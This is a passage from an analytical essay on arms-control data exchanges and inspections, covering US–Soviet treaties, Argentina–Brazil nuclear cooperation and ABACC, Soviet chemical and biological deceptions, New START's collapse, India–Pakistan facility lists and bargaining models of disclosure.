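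Coe and Vaynman also credit the design of the inspections, especially the Votkinsk scanner, with convincing Soviet negotiators that the risk was low. But they also report that in 1987 the chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, complained that the Americans would send inspectors only as far as the factory gate, and offered to let them inside. If he meant it, the Soviets did not need a scanner to protect their secrets. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some Soviet proposals were bluffs, and the later quarrel over a few centimetres of X-ray image makes this plausible.

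The design may have mattered at least as much to the Americans. Once Gorbachev was willing to accept inspectors, Washington had to decide how many to allow into its own factories, and it retreated from the demands it had made before he came to power. Watching one gate in each country gave the Americans most of what they wanted to know about the SS-20 and kept Soviet inspectors away from the stealth aircraft.

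Better engineering explains less in the case of nuclear tests. Seismic methods were probably already good enough to check the 150-kiloton limit, and Moscow allowed American seismometers near its test site in 1986. The main obstacle to the treaty in the 1980s was disagreement in Washington over whether to restrict testing at all.

The telemetry rules depended on Gorbachev's willingness to sign them, but they outlasted his presidency. The Soviet Union dissolved less than five months after START was signed, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. Russia and the United States then exchanged telemetry tapes until the treaty expired in 2009, under leaders who trusted each other much less than Gorbachev and Bush had.

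## Argentina and Brazil open their secret nuclear programmes, 1979–1994

Between 1983 and 1988, Argentina and Brazil told each other about secret nuclear plants and let each other's presidents tour them. They agreed to formal inspections only in 1990. The American and Soviet governments followed the opposite order, agreeing on inspections before they revealed where their missiles were.

In the late 1970s military governments ruled Argentina and Brazil, and their armed forces had plans for war with each other. Both countries were also secretly working to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Slightly enriched uranium fuels reactors, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. Argentina was building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. In Brazil the army, navy and air force each had laboratories in what Brazilians came to call the "parallel" programme.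 Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states give up nuclear weapons, and neither opened these sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the international nuclear inspections known as safeguards.

*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler 2015) is the source of much of what is known about how officials saw these events. It is the transcript of a conference where historians questioned former officials from both countries about declassified documents. The editors warn that the officials tended to describe events as smoother than they were, because both countries use the success of their cooperation to resist more intrusive outside controls.

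### The dam and the first accord

A dispute over water held up nuclear talks between Argentina and Brazil. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Between 1967 and 1979, Argentine and Brazilian officials tried at least four times to draft a nuclear agreement and failed each time. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, said the talks could move forward only after the two countries had settled the dispute over the dam. When Brazil suggested nuclear cooperation in August 1979, Argentina set the same condition.

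They settled the dispute that October, when Argentina accepted the dam and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the agreement on the river. In May 1980 President João Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian head of state since 1935 and signed a nuclear cooperation accord with President Jorge Videla. The accord covered peaceful work and did not require either government to reveal its enrichment projects, and Argentina kept its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu secret for three more years.

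### A letter before the press conference

On 18 November 1983 Argentina's last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, told Brazil's president, Figueiredo, that Argentina had learned to enrich uranium and was about to announce it. In *Letter, Argentinian President Bignone to Brazilian President Figueiredo* (1983), he promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes and enclosed the text of the announcement. Figueiredo was travelling in Senegal, and his reply, *Letter, Brazilian President Figueiredo to Argentinian President Bignone* (1983), thanked Bignone for "the courtesy of the information". A Brazilian newspaper printed both letters on 19 November.

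Brazil therefore learned of the plant at most a day or so before the public did. Argentina also wrote to the IAEA and to every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Britain, which had defeated it in the Falklands War the year before. Still, Brazilian officials appreciated that their government learned about the plant from Argentina's letter rather than from the press.

Brazil could not tell from Bignone's promise whether Argentina had a small pilot plant or the start of a bomb programme, so Brazilian officials relied on their own research. Argentina was using gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 passes through only slightly faster, so the process needs many stages and a great deal of electricity. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then on the staff of Brazil's National Security Council, recalled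 that a diplomat at the embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the power supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it was too small for enriching uranium on a significant scale.

A weak power supply was good evidence against industrial production, but weaker evidence against a slow attempt to make a single bomb. An efficient diffusion plant uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, and the uranium for one simple bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. That is 12 million kilowatt-hours, or about 1.4 megawatts running all year, though a small pilot plant would need more. Fuelling a large power reactor takes around twenty times as much electricity.

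Brazil kept competing despite the advance notice. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that the announcement surprised Brazilian authorities, who redoubled their own work on enrichment and succeeded in 1987.

### Brazil turns down inspections

According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, the American congressman Paul Findley had proposed in 1977 that both countries settle such doubts by giving up any plan for a nuclear device and inspecting each other's facilities. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once, but the Argentines liked it and kept returning to it.

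In 1984 Roberto Abdenur, a Brazilian diplomat, informally suggested a declaration in which the two countries would renounce nuclear explosions, including "peaceful" ones for uses such as excavation, which require much the same device as a bomb. Argentina agreed and soon asked for mutual inspections as well. The Brazilian foreign ministry then found that it could not persuade the rest of the government to support even the declaration, and had to withdraw the proposal.

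Argentina's new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, tried again in 1985, after Brazil also returned to civilian rule under José Sarney. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* reports that Brazilian media that autumn quoted the army minister as favouring a Brazilian bomb, and the Argentine ambassador asked for an explanation. It also describes how a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route on 10 October to fly over Pilcaniyeu twice. Alfonsín still held his first meeting with Sarney in November, at Foz do Iguaçu on the border, and toured the Itaipu dam to show that the old quarrel was over. Sarney's government again refused inspections but agreed to a joint working group on nuclear policy.

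### The presidents visit the secret plants

In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, to test nuclear explosives. The Brazilian government told Argentina the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, recalled that his colleagues had doubted this because the site looked unsuitable for waste. But they did not believe a test was near, and Alfonsín's government decided not to make a fuss.

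Their doubts were reasonable. Castro Neves remembered a document in which the air force minister urged Figueiredo to set off a nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the day before civilians took over. The minister admitted in it that Brazil lacked the means, and Figueiredo called the idea madness. Brazil's explanation of the shafts was probably incomplete at best, and Argentina kept cooperating despite having reason to think Brazil was not telling it everything.

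Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney came in July 1987 with about a hundred people. Officials in Brasília saw that they would have to open their own enrichment plant at Aramar, in the state of São Paulo. Rex Nazareth, who ran Brazil's nuclear commission, had opposed the trip because he feared growing pressure for openness. Adolfo Saracho, who had run nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said Argentina had thought about a return visit but had not made it a condition.

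Sarney reciprocated within months. In early September he sent an adviser, Rubens Ricupero, to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín, before the public announcement, that Brazil could now enrich uranium too. Alfonsín visited Aramar in April 1988, and in November the two presidents visited Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, where Argentina was developing a way to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

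The visits were a poor form of verification. Ornstein recalled that the presidents could not easily follow many of the technical explanations. Technicians from both countries, who had been visiting each other's laboratories since before Sarney's trip, could learn more. They could judge a plant's size and capacity, but their hosts withheld some details of how the equipment was made. Even an expert on a tour could not tell whether uranium had left the plant the week before, or whether another plant existed elsewhere.

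### How ABACC inspects

Fernando Collor, who became Brazil's president in 1990, had more authority than Sarney, a vice-president who had taken office because the president-elect died. In September Collor sealed a shaft at Cachimbo and renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations. That month his science minister disclosed that the armed forces had given Collor a secret fifty-page plan for a nuclear weapons programme. In November Collor and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced a common system of accounting for all nuclear material in both countries, with mutual inspections.

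Argentina and Brazil exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities and stocks in January 1991, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, a discussion among people who designed the system. They started inspecting each other soon afterwards, before they had a treaty. They signed one in Guadalajara, Mexico, that July. It banned both countries from making, testing or acquiring any nuclear explosive and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

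The system works much like a financial audit. The operator of each plant declares how much nuclear material it holds and every delivery and shipment. Inspectors then weigh and sample what is there and calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050 left. If the inspectors find 1,048, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing two kilograms. Seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them between visits.

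Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. An Argentine engineer who inspects a Brazilian plant has the training to notice something odd and no national reason to hide it. According to ABACC, the inspectors first go to the agency for a briefing on the plant and to collect equipment and metal seals. They then inspect the plant, always accompanied by its operator, and afterwards write a report and return the equipment.

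Other countries had less reason to be satisfied with this arrangement, because two governments that both disliked outside controls could agree to overlook each other's violations. On 13 December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA therefore signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which took effect in 1994 and put all nuclear material in the two countries under IAEA safeguards as well. The agreement provides for joint inspections (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012, *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*). The two agencies save money by visiting together, but each reaches its own conclusions. By 2017 ABACC was inspecting 76 facilities (Kassenova, 2017, *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina*).

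### Why the two governments opened up

Generals signed the 1980 accord and sent the 1983 letter, so the return of civilian rule can't explain how cooperation began. It helps more to explain the visits, because Alfonsín wanted to break with the military past and repair Argentina's reputation, and both presidents could use their friendship to strengthen their authority over the armed forces. But Brazil kept refusing inspections under a civilian president, so civilian rule alone was not enough to secure them.

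Argentina and Brazil both resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they regarded as unfair, and American restrictions on nuclear exports, which hurt them both. Argentine officials said they had built Pilcaniyeu because the United States had held up uranium for a reactor Argentina was building in Peru. An Argentine official could therefore see a secret Brazilian plant as a response to American restrictions rather than a threat to Argentina. Their shared resentment also helps explain why the two countries preferred to inspect each other before letting in the IAEA. But they had shared these grievances since the late 1960s, through more than a decade of failed talks.

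The economic crisis fits the timing of the last step better. Both countries had heavy debts and high inflation in the 1980s, and Menem and Collor won office by promising to fix the economy. Secret nuclear work cost money and made foreign governments and investors suspicious. A government could have saved the money by closing plants, but it needed inspections to remove the suspicion.

Ricupero stressed the importance of technical parity. He said it was very hard to persuade the nuclear establishment to move forward while Brazilians thought they were behind, and that Brazil's success in 1987 was "as if we had tied the game". The record partly supports him. Argentina, which both sides thought was ahead, had asked for inspections since the 1970s, and Brazil opened Aramar only after it had caught up. Castro Neves recalled worrying that Brazil's facilities would compare badly with Argentina's.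 But formal inspections were still three years away in 1987, so parity probably removed only one of several obstacles.

The most important condition for disclosure was probably that neither country expected to fight the other. After 1979 they had no active dispute over territory or water. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes them as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that their political rivalry never became a nuclear one. If so, they had much less to lose from disclosure than the United States and the Soviet Union did, because revealing the location of an enrichment plant is dangerous only if the neighbour might bomb it.

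### What the small steps achieved

The two governments disclosed their programmes in stages, much as Schelling advised dividing a bargain into small parts. They lost almost nothing by sending the letters of 1983 and 1987, because the news was about to become public anyway. The visits revealed more, and the inspections let each side check the other's figures. At every stage before 1990, either government could have stopped without having exposed much.

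It is harder to show that the early steps caused the later ones. Brazil turned down inspections after the first letter and after the first summit, and accepted them only under a new president. But the early steps clearly prepared the people who would do the work. From 1988 the joint working group was a permanent committee, supposed to meet every 120 days. Nuclear Engineering International credits the experts at these meetings with designing the inspection system that Menem and Collor adopted. That would explain how the two governments could exchange lists within about two months of the presidents' declaration.

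### What Brazil still keeps from inspectors

Brazil enriches uranium in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges in its new plant at Resende and put screens around them. Brazilian officials said they were protecting an original design from industrial spies. Some outside experts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide how much of the design came from abroad, and Mallea and colleagues report that the parallel programme did acquire centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe.

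Inspectors can do much of their work without seeing a centrifuge, by weighing the uranium that goes in and comes out and measuring how enriched it is. But a hidden pipe could feed in undeclared uranium or draw off a more enriched product. Later in 2004 Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could see more of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges while the machines stayed covered. As with the scanner at Votkinsk, this gave inspectors the information they needed to detect cheating without revealing the design.

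Submarine fuel is harder to inspect. Brazil's navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the 1970s and began its enrichment work largely for that purpose. A submarine may be at sea for months with its fuel sealed inside the reactor, where no inspector can measure it. The fuel's design and rate of use could also reveal how well the submarine performs. The Quadripartite Agreement allows a government to use nuclear material for naval propulsion under special procedures, which it must first negotiate with the inspectors. Brazil sent the IAEA an initial proposal in 2022, and the talks appear to have been unfinished in 2026. The submarine is not expected until the 2030s.

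## Incomplete declarations and the end of data exchange, 1989–2026

Brazil put screens around its centrifuges but did not deny having them. The Soviet Union hid much more at the end of the Cold War. It left its newest nerve agents out of its declaration of chemical weapons, and it let foreign visitors into biological weapons laboratories but lied about the work done there.

### The chemical agents left off the list

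On 23 September 1989 in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, US Secretary of State James Baker and Shevardnadze signed a memorandum on chemical weapons. Diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a worldwide ban, and the two governments wanted to try out the declarations and inspections it would need. The *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), a US fact sheet, describes two phases. In Phase I the two sides would exchange general data and visit sites the host chose. In Phase II they would exchange detailed data and check it through inspections.

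That December the Soviet Union declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States 29,000, according to *Arms Control* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US government's *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, a draft of the American declaration, listed the stock by type, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and the ingredients of binary weapons, which mix two less dangerous chemicals into a nerve agent. The draft was apparently marked secret but releasable to the Soviet Union, so the Soviet government would receive details withheld from the American public.

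Each side visited the other three times between June 1990 and February 1991. The visits could not establish whether either declaration was complete, since no host would choose to show a secret site. The Americans did learn that the Soviet Union had no plant that could destroy its stock and would need a great deal of money and technology to build one, although the two governments had agreed in June 1990 to start destroying their weapons by the end of 1992. GAO reported that the agreement then stalled over inspection procedures because the Soviets wanted to convert their production plants to civilian use.

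In September 1992 two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Soviet laboratories had secretly developed a new kind of nerve agent, later known as Novichok. Mirzayanov, who had worked at the institute responsible, said the work had continued after 1987, when Moscow claimed to have stopped making chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets, which more or less confirmed his account, and dropped the case in 1994.

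Russia has never declared its Novichok agents, but the declared total of 40,000 tonnes may still have been accurate. If the laboratories had made ten tonnes of Novichoks, leaving them out would have lowered the total by 0.025%, probably less than the error in measuring the rest. The Americans could infer a good deal from the declared tonnage about what the Soviet army could use in a large war, but nothing about what Soviet chemists had learned to make.

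Phase II could not fill this gap. The two sides exchanged detailed data in June 1994, and each could then make five inspections. Three of the five were either "challenge" inspections or a trial of one. A challenge inspection usually means a visit to a suspicious site that the other side has not declared, but under the memorandum, inspectors had to choose from the other side's list of declared sites. More inspections would therefore not have brought the Americans any closer to an undeclared laboratory.

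The worldwide ban took effect in 1997, and in September 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock. Less than six months later, an attacker used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Perkovich's *No Losers* counts assassinations with chemical weapons among Russia's treaty violations. Moscow kept these agents secret when its relations with Washington were better than at any time since 1945, so bad relations can't explain the original omission. Russia was able to leave the agents out because inspectors could check only what it had declared.

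### Visits to the biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides no inspections to check compliance. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large secret programme. The fullest account of what followed is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits.

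President Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information. In 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint American and British team to laboratories belonging to Biopreparat, which Moscow had set up in 1973 as a civilian cover for weapons work. The two sides then negotiated the length of each visit, the size of the team and its vaccinations. These talks gave the laboratories time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The team visited four institutes in January 1991, and Kelly reports serious trouble at three of them.

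| Institute | What the visitors wanted to examine | How the hosts responded |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Chambers for testing aerosols, and plague laboratories | They refused entry to parts of the building, claiming quarantine |
| Koltsovo | Research on smallpox | Technical staff admitted it, then senior officials contradicted them |
| Leningrad | Test chambers, enclosed milling machines and work on plague | They said the chambers were for farming projects and the mills ground salt |

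A Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites in December. The United States had run its own biological weapons programme until 1969, and some of the equipment was still there. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas the visitors saw run-down storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons, and at Fort Detrick in Maryland they saw partly dismantled test chambers. They concluded that the Americans had a "mothballed capability".

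Early in 1992 Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement in which Russia said it had ended the offensive programme. Russia also agreed to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time. For military sites, the three governments promised only to set up working groups. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted the statement as saying that visits would include "unlimited access", samples, talks with staff and recordings. By May 1993 the negotiators had agreed rules that limited the recordings and samples.

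The Americans and British made four more site visits in Russia in October 1993 and January 1994, including a return to Obolensk. At the three new sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for equipment to fill weapons. The hosts defined a site by its legal owner, so the visitors could enter a suspicious building next door that belonged to someone else only by giving up one of their four visits. In Britain, a minister refused to tell Parliament which sites officials had visited, citing commercial confidentiality.

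In April 1994 the Americans and British gave the Russians a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. They probably lost little, because the work had ended decades earlier, but Russia gave nothing in return. At a meeting in Moscow that autumn the Russians described their past programme, though in far less detail than the others expected. Russia never opened its military sites. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, listed five of these in 2013, including the institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The process ended in April 1996, when the American secretary of state did not answer a letter from Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister.

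Verification was weak because visitors had no right to enter the most important sites and too little time or freedom at the others. But better rules would have required Russia's consent, and Russia was not willing to give a full account of the programme. Washington and London could have pressed harder. Kelly says they struggled to keep senior politicians interested when they also wanted Russian help on issues that seemed easier to settle. On his account, good relations with Yeltsin made the investigation possible but also limited how far the Western governments would push it.

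The official reports on the visits are classified, so outsiders can't check Kelly's descriptions against them. But Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who took part in the 1991 visits, defected the following year and confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors.

### How return visits helped the side that was cheating

Gorbachev's invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected visits to Western sites. They may have needed these visits to win over laboratory directors, who were shocked at having to show foreigners their secret work. However, once each side was inspecting the other, Western countries were under suspicion too.

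A country that gave up its weapons programme can have much the same equipment as one that is hiding a programme. Suppose visitors would find suspicious fermenters or test chambers 90% of the time in a country that is cheating, and 60% of the time in one that gave up its weapons years ago. An observer who starts with even odds and learns of such a find should raise the probability of cheating only to 60%. If visitors to both countries report the same discovery, the probability rises equally for both. A Soviet official could therefore describe accurately what his team had seen at Pine Bluff and still make the United States and the Soviet Union look equally guilty.

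The equipment that Russian visitors saw in 1994 at a former American weapons plant in Vigo, Indiana, clearly dated from the 1940s. In Russia, documents, samples and frank conversations with staff would have shown how old the equipment was and what it was for, but the hosts withheld them. Alibekov later wrote that the American sites had convinced him the United States had no programme, but that his superiors wanted a report that it had one.

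Giving each side the same number of visits also favoured the side with more to hide. The Americans and British had reason to inspect many more than four sites in Russia, but for each extra one the Russians could have demanded another in the West. Moscow could order its state-owned laboratories to open, but the Western sites might belong to private companies. The Russians asked to see two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit them. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the convention.

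The agreement tried to limit this by requiring each side to explain its suspicions before a visit. The Russians said they suspected Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, of making anthrax. In fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. A state that wants to make a counter-accusation can usually find something to suspect, and the visit gives the accusation some publicity even if inspectors find nothing.

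Kelly believes tougher negotiators might have avoided reciprocal visits, but he admits reciprocity kept the process going. Without it, the Soviets might have stopped after the first four institutes. The Western governments would then have missed the evidence they gathered in 1993 and 1994, though they would also have avoided the dispute with the drug companies.

### The warhead totals that Russia withheld

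The American and Russian governments were also discussing a data exchange on nuclear warheads. START limited missiles and bombers but not the warheads in storage. In 1991 and 1992 the two countries had promised to destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without any means of checking. Hafemeister writes in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* that it is still unknown whether they fully kept this promise. The CIA could say only that Russia had between 5,000 and 15,000 of these warheads to destroy.

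Fetter (2003) argues in *Stockpile declarations* that ignorance of a rival's stockpile can lead to needless spending and even conflict. In September 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and of the plutonium and enriched uranium used in them. In January 1995 the United States presented a list of the data it wanted to exchange.

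American law barred the government from giving secret nuclear data to any country that was not a military ally. Congress had made an exception for Russia, but the two governments still had to sign an agreement to protect whatever they shared. Clinton and Yeltsin therefore promised regular exchanges in their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1995), but ruled out handing over any information until the agreement took effect.

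The arrangements never took effect because Russia broke off the talks in late 1995. The Arms Control Association's *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* reports that Russia refused to complete the agreement on protecting data and never publicly explained why. American officials suspected that recent personnel changes in Moscow were the reason, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords*. The best-known change, Primakov's appointment as foreign minister, came in January 1996, after the talks had stopped.

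Hafemeister gives three reasons suggested by the American nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn. Russia had a long tradition of secrecy, many American officials did not want Russians in their own facilities, and Washington never offered Moscow enough in return. There is some evidence for the third. When the United States was buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, it paid $100 million in advance and Russia accepted closer monitoring of the plants that processed the uranium, so Moscow was evidently willing to trade secrecy sometimes.

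The two governments also wanted to know different things. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies reported in 1998 that Russia worried about stored American warheads that could go back onto missiles, while the Americans worried about Russia's short-range weapons. Learning the other's total would not have removed either worry, and each government was reluctant to give up the weapons the other feared. The Center also blames NATO's expansion and American missile defence policy for the wider halt in reductions. Both disputes got worse after 1995, so they better explain why the talks did not resume than why they stopped.

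Russia withdrew before it had given a figure that anyone could check, so a failed inspection can't have caused the breakdown. But weak verification reduced what the Americans could expect to gain. Satellites can't see warheads in storage, and Bukharin and Luongo found that published estimates of the Russian stockpile were uncertain by 5,000 warheads (*U.S. Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*, 1999). Russia could have understated its total by one or two thousand without giving American analysts solid grounds to object. This may be one reason Washington never offered more for the data.

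In 2010 the United States published its warhead total, 5,113, without waiting for Russia, which has not published its own.

### New START and its suspension

Exchanges of data on missiles and bombers were more successful for a while. After START expired in 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. The treaty did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons, on which the earlier talks had failed.

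Twice a year each side gave the other an updated database of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, including where they were based. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. When one moved to another base, left a factory or was sent to be destroyed, its owner had to notify the other side. The two governments sent each other more than 25,000 such notices in twelve years. They could also exchange telemetry from up to five missile launches a year, whereas START had required tapes from nearly every test.

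Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Cheating on a scale large enough to matter would therefore have been risky.

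The last full exchange gave these totals for 1 September 2022.

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads counted as deployed | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

By then the inspections had stopped. Both governments suspended them in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. A former American official told RFE/RL that Russia then refused to resume them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia formally barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would stay within its limits, and Russia continued to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

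Putin argued that the Americans could not expect to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck one of these bases, Engels, in December. The complaint had some substance, because up-to-date notices of which bombers were where could help someone plan an attack, even though foreign governments had known the locations of the bases for decades. But Russia had agreed to give the United States this information, and it offered no public evidence that Washington had passed it to Ukraine.

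The United States responded in kind by withholding information. In March 2023 it stopped sending its detailed database, and in June it stopped sending most notifications and telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. It still stayed within the limits, and in May it voluntarily published its main totals.

The threat of losing the other side's data, which in theory keeps both sides honest, was weak here because, as at the time of Open Skies, Moscow could learn far more from public sources than Washington could. In 2022, Russia declared an exact warhead count, which was one below the limit. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year, but it could not be sure.

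New START failed even though its verification was much better than that of the chemical or biological exchanges. Its inspections were a good way to catch a government that pretended to comply, but they could not keep a government in the treaty once it wanted to use the treaty as leverage in another dispute, as happened with the war in Ukraine.

The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and its terms did not allow another extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume data exchanges or inspections. The two governments had made no formal agreement when the treaty expired, and no successor appears to have replaced it by October 2026. Russia and the United States can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but neither has the right to inspect the other's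 missiles and count the warheads on them.

### The lists India and Pakistan still exchange

India and Pakistan have kept up a much smaller exchange through several crises. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. To make this workable, every 1 January each gives the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude. The lists cover reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material, but omit the amount of material at each site and the number of weapons either country has. Neither side publishes its list.

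India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities in 1992. They continued after fighting a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, massing troops on their border in 2001 and 2002, and Indian aircraft bombing a target inside Pakistan in 2019. In May 2025 they attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. They reportedly exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year in a row.

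Large nuclear plants are hard to hide from satellites, so each government already knows where most of the other's plants are. The coordinates could help an attacker, but both countries have promised not to attack these sites, and the list would not make either side's targeting much more accurate. Stopping the exchange would save almost nothing and might look like preparation for a strike on a reactor.

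The lack of inspections has probably also helped keep the exchange going. Each government reportedly suspected the other of leaving an enrichment plant off its first list. Both could complain and go on exchanging lists, whereas inspectors could have turned that suspicion into a formal accusation of cheating, and perhaps a reason to end the exchange. An incomplete list still serves the limited purpose of showing the other air force which sites to avoid. Leaving out a plant mainly hurts the side that does so, since the other side has no notice that the plant is one it promised not to bomb.

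## Theories of when disclosure is possible, and how they fit the record

India and Pakistan can keep exchanging lists partly because neither has to believe that the other's list is complete, but most disclosures are useless unless the rival believes them. Political scientists have several explanations for when a government can convince a rival without giving up more than it is willing to, and each fits only some of the cases since 1940.

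Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight at all. Both sides lose something in a war, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One of his answers is that a state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to misrepresent them.

A hypothetical example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. A thinks the two are equally likely. A strong B expects 60 from a war and will refuse any smaller offer, while a weak B will settle for 30. A can't rely on B's claim to be strong, because a weak B would say the same to get 60 instead of 30. If A offers 60, it keeps 40. If A offers 30, it keeps 70 when B is weak and expects 20 from fighting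 when B is strong, an average of 45. A therefore offers 30 and accepts a 50% chance of a war that B could have prevented by proving its strength.

A state that can prove its strength may still choose not to. Coe and Vaynman point to later models in which a state hides its strength, even when doing so leads to war, because its rival would use the information to prepare countermeasures.

Fearon's argument about war also fits the Soviet air show of 1955 well. Moscow made a few M-4 bombers look like many, then refused the Open Skies flights that would have exposed the bluff. The argument is less useful for the end of New START, because Russia suspended the treaty even though years of inspections and notices had left it and the United States with few secrets about each other's deployed missiles.

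### Showing enough, but not too much

A government that wants to prove it isn't building a weapon can let its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore think that private information can't be the whole reason states so rarely limit their arms. They attribute governments' refusal to allow inspections to the transparency–security trade-off, and their model shows when this trade-off rules out a deal.

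A simplified version, again with invented numbers, has two steps. Suppose B has promised not to build a certain weapon. B gains 20 by cheating if A misses it and loses 60 if A catches it. If A catches cheating with probability p, B can expect

20(1 − p) − 60p = 20 − 80p

from cheating. Once p reaches 0.25, cheating no longer pays, so monitoring has to be at least that good.

Monitoring also has to be safe for B. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to B, but the access that lets A detect cheating also reveals things A could use in a war. If B loses 30p from this exposure, where p is the level of monitoring, it can accept a p of up to 0.33. A deal is then possible at any p between 0.25, the minimum that deters cheating, and 0.33. If inspectors have to enter more sensitive places and B loses 50p, it can accept a p of only up to 0.20. That is too little to deter cheating, so no deal is possible, although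 both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

A can escape the problem if its own satellites and spies already give it a p of 0.25, because B then doesn't have to open anything. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. They call a deal that needs B's cooperation an open deal.

In the full model the two states bargain over many rounds, and the cost of exposure comes from what A might do next. Once inspectors have shown A where B is weak, A may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping its side of the bargain. A can't convincingly promise not to, so B keeps the inspectors out, and A then has no way of knowing whether B is arming. Under a closed deal, B stays honest if

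δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

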